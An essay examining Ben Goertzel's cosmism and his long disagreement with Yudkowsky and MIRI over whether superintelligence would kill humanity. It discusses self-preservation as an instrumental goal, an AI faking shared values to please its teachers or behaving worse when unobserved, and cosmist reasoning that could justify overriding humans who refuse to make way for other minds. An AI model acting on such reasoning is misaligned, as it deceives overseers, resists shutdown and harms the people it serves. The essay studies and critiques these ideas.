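# Ben Goertzel's cosmism and what advanced AI should value

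## What is Goertzel's cosmism, and what place does it give to humans?

Ben Goertzel, born in 1966, is an American computer scientist and entrepreneur who, according to Wikipedia's *Ben Goertzel*, helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence". He founded and still leads SingularityNET, a project for running AI services over a decentralised network. Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* recounts how he has also organised much of the research field since the 2000s through books, workshops and conferences. He calls his philosophy cosmism, and its central claim is that joy, growth and choice matter wherever minds exist. Humans matter in this view but have no special rank, and the implications of that become important once far more capable minds exist.

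Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn, transfer knowledge and cope with new situations at least as broadly as a human. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual tasks. An AGI might reach that level by self-modification (rewriting its own code, goals or design). Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit the values it ought to serve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded as the Singularity Institute, studies alignment. Its leaders argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Goertzel, once the institute's director of research, rejects that argument.

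### The word and the book

In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) sets out his own version of cosmism and traces the term to the Russian cosmists of the mid-1800s. Prisco (2010), in *Book Review*, dates it to about 1900, which better fits the group's most famous member, the rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who was born in 1857. Tsiolkovsky believed that colonising space would perfect the human race and make it immortal, and he thought of atoms as in some way alive. Nikolai Fedorov, another Russian cosmist, hoped that science would one day resurrect the dead.

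Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher and a friend of Goertzel's, later used the word in a harsher sense. His "Cosmists" want to build machines of unlimited intelligence and send them out into the universe, and they consider the fate of one species on one planet insignificant by comparison. He predicts a world war between them and the "Terrans", who want humans to remain the dominant species. Goertzel hopes the war never comes, but he cannot rule out violence. He calls de Garis's usage "generally harmonious" with his own but not identical, and does not say whether they disagree about the insignificance of humanity.

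He defines cosmism more mildly, as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. He began the book as a series of blog posts in 2009 and chose its title partly by elimination. "Transhumanism" and "posthumanism" kept the focus on humanity, which felt wrong to him, and "singularitarianism" tied everything to one hypothetical event, a period of sudden, runaway technological change.

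The Ten Cosmist Convictions appear near the front of A Cosmist Manifesto. Giulio Prisco, an Italian futurist, drafted them for the mailing list of a group called the Order of Cosmic Engineers, and Goertzel edited and slightly extended them. The list begins with humans merging with technology. It goes on to sentient AI and "uploading", the transfer of a human mind from a brain to another medium such as a computer, and then to travel to the stars and resurrection by "copying" the dead into the future. The word "will" appears throughout the list, and Prisco explains that he means it as a statement of intent, not a claim that any of this is inevitable. According to the first conviction, some people will stay human, with many more options than now, while others will grow into something else.

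### Patterns, and the values that follow

The manifesto's account of the world starts with patterns. Goertzel defines a pattern as a representation of something as something simpler. For example, the instruction "write 01 fifty times" is a pattern in a string of a hundred alternating digits because it is shorter than the string and produces the same digits. Minds differ in what they find simple, so whether something counts as a pattern depends on the mind perceiving it. Patterns also tend to persist, and without this regularity no mind could predict anything. Goertzel takes the idea from the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who called it the tendency to take habits.

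Minds are patterns too. An individual mind is the set of patterns associated with an intelligent system, and the self is a habitual way in which those patterns organise themselves. It follows, for Goertzel, that the material hardly matters. If someone uploads Bob Jones to a computer with his patterns intact, the result is very likely the same mind as Bob, in just the sense in which Bob at 4:15 is the same mind as Bob at 4:14. This is a large part of why being biologically human carries so little weight in his ethics. Flesh is one place where the valuable patterns happen to live. (He does allow that a human mind without a humanlike body might quickly drift into something else.)

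Growth, the simplest of Goertzel's three values, is the making of new patterns out of old ones. He also requires continuity, meaning that old patterns have to expand and improve. A cosmos in which new patterns keep appearing and wiping out whatever came before does not count as growing.

Goertzel defines joy as the feeling of increasing unity. He takes the idea from the psychologist Paulhan, who described happiness as the feeling of increasing order, and he stresses the word "increasing". Lottery winners, he notes, are ecstatic for a while but end up no happier than other people. A contented society in which nothing changes would therefore have little joy, however pleasant it might look from outside. Goertzel also doesn't count every rush of unity equally. He says crack cocaine produces one by putting parts of the mind to sleep, whereas some natural joys bind all the parts together.

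Choice means decisions by individual minds. Goertzel doubts free will in the usual sense, so he uses the philosopher Henrik Walter's idea of natural autonomy. On this view, a person owns an action if they could have done otherwise in very similar circumstances, if the action makes sense given what led to it, and if they can identify with it. In *Joy, Growth and Choice*, the blog version of the relevant chapter, he observes that a cosmos could have joy and growth without containing any individuals, but that choice requires them. The three terms echo the phrase "voluntary joyous growth" from an essay he wrote in 2004.

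For Goertzel, compassion means valuing joy, growth and choice beyond oneself. He also describes it in terms of patterns. When Jim loses his wife and Bob has already lost his, the same pattern exists in both men, and some unity grows between them when the two instances meet. Goertzel does not want compassion maximised, because at its limit it would dissolve the individual, and choice along with it.

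If joy and growth can exist without individuals, cosmism must protect any particular human mainly through the value it places on choice. Continuity adds some protection, because a human who is killed and replaced with a better mind has not grown. Goertzel writes that selves that lose their continuity "vanish and are replaced".

### What backs the values

Goertzel does not claim to have proved any of this. In *What Is Cosmism?*, the opening post of the blog version, he says that cosmism, like any system of values, is something a person or group may adopt or not. He argues for adopting it on practical grounds, because he expects the prevailing philosophies to fail as guides once technology replaces the familiar human world and thinks cosmism will hold up better. He even expects that more advanced minds may find it as silly as every other human philosophy, and says he won't be upset if they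 do.

The book also makes two much grander claims, which a reader might expect to support the values. One is panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of awareness. The other is the "universal mind", the idea that the cosmos as a whole is aware. Goertzel wavered a little on both. Goertzel (2010) listed his ideas that January in *Some Cosmist Principles*, where he attributed awareness to everything and presented the universal mind as a result of that. In the finished book, he allows that "proto-awareness" may be the better word for what everything has, and he drops the phrase "as a result" from the claim about the universal mind.

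Even if both claims are true, panpsychism only widens the range of things that might matter, without ranking them. Goertzel says that people, rocks and equations are all sparks of the same kind from the standpoint of raw awareness. Any reason to treat a person better than a rock must come from somewhere else, presumably from the far richer patterns that a person contains. The universal mind gives even less guidance. He thinks humans can barely grasp its nature, says that nobody needs to settle the question, and never claims that it wants joy, growth or choice. The closest he comes to evidence for it is a suggestion that telepathy and similar powers might reflect its workings. He puts the odds that such powers are real at 90 to 10, but few scientists would agree. His values don't depend on either idea, and he seems to intend this, since he mentions the sentience of everything only as a conditional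 aside in his case for compassion.

### Humans among other minds

In the book, Goertzel argues that superhuman minds are worth creating even if narrow, obedient software could do most of what people need. In his view, helping such minds come into existence has intrinsic value, just as helping other humans does. He says they will experience joy and growth beyond human reach.

Goertzel compares creating a mind to helping a person in need, but that person already exists and is worse off without help, whereas a mind that is never created cannot miss anything. Philosophers disagree about whether creating a happy being benefits that being. Goertzel may be right that it does, but he supports the claim with an analogy rather than the argument it needs.

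Goertzel insists that nobody may force humans to transform themselves. He expects the vast majority to do so once they can, quickly or slowly, and he wants the rest left alone. He calls people who stay biologically and mentally human "legacy humans", and says that abolishing them by force would be "a rather strong violation" of choice. In return, they may not diminish the joy, growth and choice of others. He leaves open what counts as diminishing. Sabotaging a peaceful AI presumably would, but it is unclear whether holding on to a planet that other minds could put to better use would too.

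Goertzel writes that a guarantee of permanent human well-being after superintelligence arrives would be "bloody hard to come by", and that growth always involves risk. He thinks it more feasible to come close to guaranteeing a "controlled ascent" for humans who want to expand their minds gradually. His assurance is therefore stronger for people who agree to change than for those who choose to stay as they are. He presents this as a gut feeling that might change, and he expects early AGI systems to help people understand the problem better. He also worries about the danger from humans themselves, and asks whether the species needs an "AI babysitter".

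### The choice between two worlds

In the chapter on human extinction, Goertzel imagines a clear choice between a static, depressing, fascist world dominated by humans and a joyful, growing, free world with no humans in it. He says the cosmist answer is "obviously" the world without humans.

Given his definitions, it is hard to see how Goertzel could reach any other conclusion. Joy requires increasing unity, and a static world offers almost none. The changing world has more growth by definition. It also has more choice, because it is full of minds that make decisions, while most people in the fascist human world have little to decide. Compassion only extends these values to others, so it leads to the same conclusion. The human world's only advantage is that its inhabitants are human, and Goertzel gives that no weight of its own. He values humans as sentient beings and complex systems of patterns,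 and if their survival "violently contradicted higher, broader values, then the values would win".

But the example is rigged, because one world is better on every value and nobody has to decide how much each value matters. Goertzel also leaves out how the second world came to have no humans. If they chose to change themselves into something else over several generations, that is consistent with the value of choice. If somebody killed them, then by his own account that seriously violates choice, and also growth, because it breaks continuity.

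A fairer test would assume a better human world. Suppose that it is free, kind and rather slow, that a world of transhuman minds would contain much more joy and growth, and that the only way to get there is to override the humans who refuse. Joy and growth now favour the transhuman world, while choice favours leaving people alone. Goertzel accepts that it may be impossible to maximise all three values together and that there will always be "some balancing to be done", but he doesn't say how much extra joy would justify overriding one refusal. His remarks against force suggest that he may see choice as a limit on what anyone may do for the sake of joy and growth. If so, the humans in this case are safe, at least in principle. If choice is just one more value to weigh, a sufficiently joyful replacement would justify overriding them.

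Goertzel's main reassurance is that the need to remove humans to protect joy, growth and freedom will almost certainly never arise. He argues that humans will be so weak next to the minds they create that they could not seriously disturb these values in the future, even if they tried. That does make the need unlikely, but it doesn't show that humans would be safe, because they would also be too weak to resist their successors. For that, he has to rely on the successors caring about choice.

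### When technology does not remove the conflict

Goertzel's standard advice for such conflicts is to "obsolete the dilemma", which means changing the technology or the perspective so that the hard choice no longer comes up. Better contraception would make the abortion debate largely moot, and lab-grown meat would do the same for the debate over killing animals. When asked whether he would stop work on AI if he knew that it would directly harm a massive number of people, he answered in the same spirit that a path to AGI that requires massive destruction is probably a poor one, and that a better path can be found.

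This is good advice as a research strategy, and the history of contraception supports it. But it is incomplete as a way of deciding what to do, as one of Goertzel's own examples shows. He asks whether he ought to send 80 per cent of his income to starving children in Africa. He admits that he does not send even 10 per cent, partly out of selfishness and partly because he values the technologies and books that the money lets him create. He says he is never quite sure that it is right to value these over people's lives, but he is sure that technology should end scarcity and with it the dilemma. That may happen, but a child who is hungry this month cannot wait for it, so he still has to decide whether to send the money now.

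In that case the technology arrives too late, but in a harder case it never arrives. Goertzel concedes that resources will probably never be infinite and that some scarcity will always exist, but he thinks it could shrink almost to nothing relative to human desires, since there is a limit to how much a person can consume and still remain human. That is plausible for humans, but transhuman minds have no such limit, and according to cosmism they should grow. A few million legacy humans might want to keep the Earth as it is, while the minds around them could turn the same matter and sunlight into a great deal of new joy. More efficient machines would not resolve this conflict, because they would also increase what those minds could do with the planet. Moving the humans into a perfect simulation would free the planet, but if they refuse, somebody has to decide whether they keep it.

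Prisco and Goertzel give a partial answer in the eighth of the Ten Convictions, where they predict new systems of self-regulation to stop the creation of minds from running amok and exhausting the resources of the cosmos. So they saw the problem, and their solution is a rule about who may use what. Such a rule resolves a dilemma rather than making it obsolete, and to write one they would need the priorities among joy, growth and choice that the book leaves open. In *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism*, Cannon (2010), a Mormon transhumanist who welcomed most of the convictions, raised a related doubt. He expected new scarcities to appear as old ones disappeared, and he warned that complacency would never be justified.

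### Are present people expendable?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known attack on this family of ideas. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the race among companies to build AGI grew out of these movements. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres traces the whole bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian cosmism.

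The most relevant part of the criticism here is that such views make living people expendable. Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, sums up Torres's charge that the bundle trivialises the lives and sufferings of people who exist now by finding greater importance in the trillions of posthumans who might exist later. Torres relies heavily on a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the future could hold 10^52 digital lives, the expected number is 10^50. Cutting the risk of losing them by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is then worth 10^30 lives, vastly more than the roughly eight billion people alive today.

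Goertzel does no such sums. His case for superhuman minds rests on the quality of what they will experience, and he gives no figure for how many future minds would outweigh a present one. Ozy Brennan, in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questioned whether the label tells anyone anything, and in this instance the doubt seems fair. An objection to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous populations lands squarely on Bostrom's argument and only glances off the manifesto. (Brennan also treats cosmism as a near-synonym of extropianism, which passes over the panpsychism and most of the talk of patterns.)

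One version of the objection does apply to Goertzel, and a reader raised it in 2010 in the comments under *What Is Cosmism?*. The reader wrote that if Hitler had killed every non-German on Earth and replaced them with an equal number of Germans, there would have been no net loss of intelligence or consciousness. Would a cosmist be indifferent to a mass killing as long as machine minds of equal number or quality replaced the dead? Goertzel had replied to earlier comments on that page but not to this one. His book does provide grounds for an answer. Killing people overrides their choice about as completely as anything can, and replacing them breaks the continuity that growth requires. He also says outright that cosmism encourages humans to transform themselves by their own intention and does not encourage their abolition. This is enough to reject the reader's example, where the killing brings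 no gain in joy or growth to weigh against the crime. If the replacements were a thousand times more joyful, the answer would again depend on whether choice is a limit on what may be done or a quantity to be weighed against other values.

Sirius defended Goertzel while interviewing Torres for *Mindplex*, the magazine Goertzel leads, a few months before the paper came out. Sirius, who had edited a transhumanist magazine and knew Goertzel, said that Goertzel is a humanist who wants to lift everybody up and has no wish to exploit, enslave or kill anyone. Torres readily agreed that transhumanists vary a great deal, and explained that the acronym is meant to point to the worst aspects of these movements, which Torres thinks have become the most influential. The two hardly disagreed about Goertzel himself. His good intentions offer some protection while he is the one applying the values, but he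 hopes to give values like these to minds that will apply them without him. Those minds would have to decide for themselves how much weight to give a human's refusal.

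## Why does he reject MIRI's argument that superintelligence would probably kill everyone?

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that such minds would give a human's refusal no weight. He and Goertzel have known each other since the late 1990s, when they belonged to the same small mailing lists and agreed about a good deal. Both thought it obvious that physics allows intelligence far greater than ours. Yudkowsky coined the word "mindplex" at Goertzel's request, for a network of minds more unified than a society but less unified than a single mind.

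In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind, Goertzel's AI company in New York, to persuade the staff to stop trying to build AGI, or at least to think much harder about making it safe. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his October 2025 review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Goertzel recalls that on the same visit Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself. Goertzel calls this a contradiction. It looks less like one if, as he told Shapira in 2026, Yudkowsky believed at the time that he alone knew how to build a safe superintelligence.

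Goertzel later worked with Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute. He describes this in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, also carries. In 2008 the institute and his company Novamente provided the first funding for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and he took the title of director of research. (His 2025 review places this in the early 2000s, but the 2010 account is much closer to the events.) He says the only research he directed there was OpenCog. The institute lost interest in the project after a change of leadership, and he gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

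### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wrote the post because many readers had commented on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail. One told him that going ahead without being 100 per cent sure of safety amounted to committing the Holocaust. He replied that avoiding beneficial AGI because of speculative worries was closer to "killing my grandma", since AGI could help cure her diseases.

The Scary Idea, as he calls it, is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He could find no clear statement of the argument for it, so he put one together from conversations and online writings. It has four premises:

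- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly diverge into something with little respect for them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, meaning a rise to superintelligence too fast for people to correct.
- Unless it starts from a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff will very likely produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

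Goertzel granted that the conclusion follows from these premises. He found the premise about random minds plausible. He also wondered whether great intelligence might give a mind a sense of connection with the universe that would keep it from crushing others, but he was no surer of this than of the opposite.

Goertzel doubts that human value is fragile. It has changed throughout history and already takes many forms, and he expects it to keep changing alongside AGI. But this misses what Yudkowsky means by "fragile", which is that leaving out a single part of human value can ruin the result. A superintelligence with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated forever. That would be a disaster by Goertzel's own standards, since nothing in it would grow. Nearly everyone gets bored, despite thousands of years of disagreement about values,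 so the variety Goertzel points to doesn't show that this part can be left out.

In 2010, Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual.

He also had no strong view on how a takeoff would end if it began with an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He thought the answer would depend on features that researchers could discover by building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics. Humanity could then choose to go on, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. Most engineering proceeds like this, and it works as long as the lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. MIRI fears that they won't. A robot butler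 can't take over the world, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a system that could would behave, and people may not survive the first real test to learn from it.

### Could anyone prove an AGI safe?

Goertzel also doubts that a provably friendly AGI is feasible. A proof applies to a mathematical computer, and connecting it to a physical one requires laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise. Somebody would have to turn "friendliness" into a precise goal, but people grasp their own values largely through empathy and experience. He also suspects that any highly intelligent system on realistic hardware must be partly unpredictable. His own GOLEM design might allow a proof, but it would need an impractical amount of computing power.

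These are good reasons to doubt the proofs, but they don't weaken the Scary Idea. If unproven AGI is deadly and proof is impossible, nobody should build AGI. To avoid that conclusion, Goertzel has to show that an unproven AGI would probably be safe enough.

The idea of formal guarantees gained support beyond MIRI in May 2024, when *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) set out a family of methods for obtaining them. Developers would need a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects on it, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. Within weeks Goertzel responded with an essay, "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". He had already argued in 2010 that halting development until somebody solved a probably unsolvable problem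 would be a grave mistake, because people die every day of things that AGI might prevent.

In 2026 his objection was more practical. He told Shapira that computers are now good at proving theorems, and that he can describe his own AGI designs mathematically. In his view, the main obstacle is that nobody has described the human world precisely enough to prove anything about what an AI would do in it. He thinks trying to do this would make a very interesting research programme, but complains that nobody will properly fund even much easier work, such as an open formalisation of all known mathematics. His position was stronger in 2010, when he doubted that a proof was possible for any practical system.

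### Intelligence and goals

The claim about random minds is closely related to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) sets out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have enormous skill of this kind and use it only to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a goal that respects humans.

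He pairs it with a second thesis, instrumental convergence. Some things are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. Two examples are staying in existence and keeping the goal unchanged, the latter because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about.

In early 2012, Goertzel debated these ideas with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). They discussed a superintelligence that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, which Goertzel called a stupid goal, out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser asked what "stupid" could mean here. He argued that the goal is silly by human standards, but a machine could still pursue it brilliantly, and he saw no reason why it would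 decide to want something else. Goertzel's best answer was that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a practical mind probably runs partly on processes that nobody wrote down as goals. As the mind interacts with the world, those processes could carry it away from its original aim. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this.

That spring, Muehlhauser and Goertzel discussed Bostrom's paper in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). Goertzel dismissed the question of what is possible "in principle" and proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in the actual world, different levels of intelligence make different goals more or less likely. He argued that a superintelligence would probably drop a goal as trivial as calculating pi, though one reader objected that plenty of clever humans are obsessed with pi. Goertzel also rejected instrumental convergence.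 Self-preservation might help with a wide range of goals, but he didn't expect AIs to pursue it unless something like natural selection had shaped them. Muehlhauser replied that planning is enough, and he seems right, because a system that can work out how to reach its goal can also work out that it will fail if someone switches it off.

Even if Goertzel is right about drift, and no superintelligence would ever tile the universe with Mickey Mouse, that rules out only the silliest goals. A superintelligence might care about mathematics, beauty, or the growth of intelligence itself, and still clear away any humans who took up room. Drift also doesn't specifically protect human values, because a process that erodes stupid goals could erode kind ones too.

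Goertzel complained that institute people who couldn't defend the Scary Idea told him to read their blog. Muehlhauser said he shared the frustration, and agreed that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for the idea, at least not to his satisfaction. Goertzel admitted in turn that although he had a strong intuition that a well-raised OpenCog would turn out benevolent, he could only argue that it might.

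He added that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's project takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is true of most software. For nuclear reactors and new drugs, governments require the strong argument from the people who want to go ahead, because mistakes there hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

### A case without random minds

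In 2010 Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute guest-lectured to a class that Goertzel and his father taught at Rutgers University. By his account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He answered that nobody proposes to build a random mind. He wants to build one with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like design, and then raise it with care. In the 2025 review he calls such systems our "mind children". He argues that people will start them off with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans, so they will come from a tiny and very unusual part of the space of possible minds.

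That is a good answer to Salamon, but MIRI's case doesn't depend on a random draw. A reader of the first dialogue with Muehlhauser gave a version without one. In that version, a hard takeoff gives an AI enormous power, and its goals become permanent as it learns to understand and rewrite itself. Unless those goals include everything important to humans, the results are horrible, and human values are too peculiar for an AI to arrive at them by itself. Developers therefore have to put the right goals in, and they can fail even if they try their best.

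Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers would fail because they grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system behaves well in training, but nobody specifies the aims that result or can reliably identify them afterwards. A system that cares about people and one that has merely learned what pleases its trainers might behave identically until they had the power to do otherwise. Yudkowsky's usual illustration is natural selection, a non-random process that favored reproduction for millions of years and still produced people who invented contraception.

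On this view even the orthogonality thesis is unnecessary. A commenter on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* argues that neither side knows which goals are compatible with enormous optimising power, so neither has reason to expect such power to lead towards things humans value. When Goertzel talks of mind children, he assumes that people know how to start an AI off with human values, but MIRI denies this.

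The book he was reviewing, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a narrower main claim than its title suggests. As a reader noted under the review, quoting the book, the claim is about building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current" methods. Goertzel criticizes the book for "treating beneficial AGI as impossible", which it doesn't claim. The mistake is odd because he has little faith in current methods himself. He doesn't think that scaling up large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will produce AGI. He is designing his own system, Hyperon, very differently, partly to make it more capable of deliberate kindness. He could have argued that Hyperon falls outside the book's claim, but then he would have had to show that its builders can set its aims more reliably than LLM developers can set those of their models.

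His objection that MIRI is too confident is stronger. Showing that AGI might kill everyone is much easier than showing that it will. An AI could end up with somewhat wrong aims and still care enough about humans to leave them alone, and showing that this is unlikely takes further argument.

His own evidence is weaker. He writes that LLMs have already shown that intelligence and values are not orthogonal, because training can influence how they behave. This shows that developers can shape values to some extent. But if the same methods can make a model either polite or rude without making it much stupider, then intelligence and values vary separately, much as Bostrom would expect.

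He also argues that more intelligent animals tend to be more compassionate, as mammals are compared with reptiles and earthworms. He thinks humans have broader compassion than most other mammals because their intelligence lets them empathise with creatures unlike themselves. Understanding another mind probably does help a person to feel for it. But mammals also nurse their young, and many live in groups, so natural selection could favour both intelligence and care. Octopuses, which mostly live alone, are intelligent but don't show much warmth. Some psychopaths understand other people very well but don't care about them. Bostrom argues that an artificial mind need not share any of the motives that evolution gave to animals. Even if the pattern held for machines, it would give humans little reassurance, since humans are compassionate and still kill tens of billions of less intelligent farm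 animals a year.

### What he accepted in 2026

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and is much closer to Yudkowsky's view, found a surprising amount of common ground with Goertzel in 2026. Goertzel agreed that superintelligence could kill everyone. He thought AI below the human level could do so too, for instance if someone connected buggy code to the American military's weapons. He had already called AGI a potential existential risk in 2010.

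Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading". But when Shapira asked him about its weakest form, that at least one possible AI has extreme intelligence and horrible values, he said this was probably true. He was less sure that such AIs are common, and he insisted that the only question worth asking is which ones people will build. His view had changed very little since 2012, when he said the thesis might be true. The charge of dishonesty also seems unfounded, since Bostrom presented the thesis as a claim about possibility from the start.

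His view of takeoff has become much more definite. He expects human-level AGI around 2029, a massive increase in its capability within six to twelve months, and something "way superhuman" a year or two later. He thinks an AGI could make itself ten or a hundred times more efficient by rewriting its software, before designing better chips. His only stated reason for expecting this to take months and not a week is that the AGI might be cautious about operating on itself. His timetable is a guess, and he writes in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, an essay from the same year, that nobody knows how fast takeoff will be. But if the guess is right, his 2010 plan becomes very hard to carry out, because researchers would have about a year to study the first human-level systems, work out a theory of their ethics and let humanity decide what to do next.

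When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Goertzel said the question wasn't very useful, because nobody has a rational way to estimate the answer. He joked that if he had to pick a number, he would pick "π percent", which is about one chance in 32. In the essay he describes human catastrophe as "unlikely yet real".

The essay also gives a better answer to the problem of fragile values than he gave in 2010. He argues that humans could survive without an AI sharing all their values. Its tastes and ultimate purposes could be completely alien as long as it never destroys, enslaves or torments people, and it could even help them flourish. That is an easier requirement to meet, but developers would still have to build an AI that never harms people, and in 2010 Goertzel thought safety was too nebulous to define. He now hopes to rely less on a definition and more on a design that people can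 inspect.

He told Shapira that he had also looked for an argument that a superintelligence that started out nasty would probably become compassionate, but had not convinced himself. He does believe he can show that one that started out compassionate would probably stay that way once it was capable enough. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on how it starts. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to give a machine the right start, while Goertzel thinks this is no harder than other major feats of engineering and compares it to building a laptop or a bridge.

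## How does he think human values and AI values should evolve together?

An AGI that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite its values, so giving it good values at the start only helps if they last. Goertzel has been asking since 2002 which values would survive this rewriting. He expects human values to keep changing, and hopes that an AGI's values will change with them rather than stay fixed, but without suddenly becoming terrible.

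### Which values would survive?

In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed building an AI whose top goal was to be good to humans. Everything else, even staying alive, would be a means to that end, so the AI would want to stay friendly whenever it changed itself. Goertzel (2002) doubted that this goal would last. In his theory of how minds work, abstract concepts sit above concrete ones and control them, and he expected any self-modifying mind to drift towards that arrangement. "Be good to humans" is a concrete rule about one species, so he expected an AI with that rule at the top to reorganise itself sooner or later and demote the rule.

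Goertzel divided his own preferred values into "Easy" and "Hard". Programmers can define the Easy ones, such as the creation of new patterns, mathematically and build them in. The Hard ones concern life and happiness, which people would have to teach because a newborn AGI has no concept of either. Though he called the whole question "anybody's guess", his own guess was that the Easy values would survive best, that the Hard ones had "at least a prayer", and that narrower rules such as "be good to humans" would do worse still.

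If Goertzel's ranking is right, the values most likely to last are those that don't refer to anyone, which is bad for humans. An AGI that kept its taste for new patterns but lost its concern for happiness could be very creative and quite indifferent to people. Goertzel saw part of this problem, noting that for an AGI that values life in general, valuing human life might be a minor rule, much as valuing cows is for humans.

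In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) proposed a single principle, "voluntary joyous growth", which means maximising happiness, growth and choice. He added growth because maximising happiness alone might turn the universe into one endless orgasm with no minds left in it. He then added choice because an AI that maximised only happiness and growth would have little reason to keep humans, who are far from maximally happy.

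He again predicted that an abstract principle would outlast "Be nice to humans". He thought it would also outlast Yudkowsky's "humaneness", the qualities people wish they had, because humaneness seemed to him too messy to survive. He believed that joy, growth and choice are attractors, patterns that many different systems tend to settle into. This was an intuition, and he wanted to test it on simple self-modifying AIs.

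He himself wrote that an AI programmed with a lust for power would probably keep it through many rewritings, because lust for power is also simple and abstract. So even if abstraction helps values last, it helps bad values as much as good ones.

In the 2004 essay, Goertzel treats choice as one value to weigh alongside joy and growth, rather than as a limit on what anyone may do to promote them. *A Cosmist Manifesto* leaves that question open. The essay says free choice for everyone is "not an absolute commandment", and when two wills conflict, Goertzel sides with the being whose choice would bring more happiness and growth to the universe. Under that rule, a human who refuses to make way for a happier, faster-growing mind loses the conflict. He also considers a version that puts choice first, but objects that minds could then choose to sit in private video games forever. By the end of the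 essay, he admits to strong leanings towards both that version and the one that leaves choice out.

His practical plan was more cautious than his principle. He proposed studying weaker AI first and then letting the public help decide, with an AI guardian as the fallback. He put forward a similar plan in 2010. He didn't think anyone could guarantee that humans could go on living as they do now. He thought the ethical course was to say so and try to persuade people that the risk was worth taking.

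### Raising an AGI

In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), Goertzel proposed two theses about how an AGI might acquire human values and what would happen to those values afterwards. He admits that the theses are "far from definitively proven", but considers them more solid than Bostrom's theses about intelligence and goals. His earlier essay at IEET gives their full wording.

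According to the Value Learning Thesis, an AGI that grows from below human level to human level will very likely act on the human values it was taught, and use them to judge human actions, if two conditions hold. The first is that its teachers instil some variety of human values consistently and thoroughly, through real interactions with people and not just in the abstract. The second is that it has little computing power beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask.

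Yudkowsky often points out that human values are complicated, which makes it unlikely that an AI would have them by chance. Goertzel replies that the same complexity makes them hard to fake. A liar has to keep track of a growing web of lies, and people who immerse themselves in a foreign culture often end up sincerely sharing its values. He adds that the human brain seems to save effort by using some of the same machinery to be itself and to simulate other people, which works best when the people involved have similar values.

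Goertzel took his inspiration from the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. Loosemore imagined an AI that follows ordinary instructions well for years and then, when somebody asks it to maximise human happiness, puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argued that an AI that could misread people so badly would have failed much simpler tests long before.

Loosemore's argument works against the worry that an AI will misunderstand people, but not against the worry that it will understand them and want only its teachers' approval, which is a much simpler goal than the whole of human morality. Pretending to share their values would take little extra effort, because the AI already has to work out what its teachers want to do as they ask.

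Goertzel would have to give up the thesis or restrict it to certain designs if experiments showed that carefully raised systems behaved worse when they believed nobody was watching, or that extra computing power made them more deceptive. He already allows that the thesis may be truer of some designs than others, and wants developers to favour those designs. The condition about computing power is also awkward for him, since it stops holding once an AGI starts making itself more efficient.

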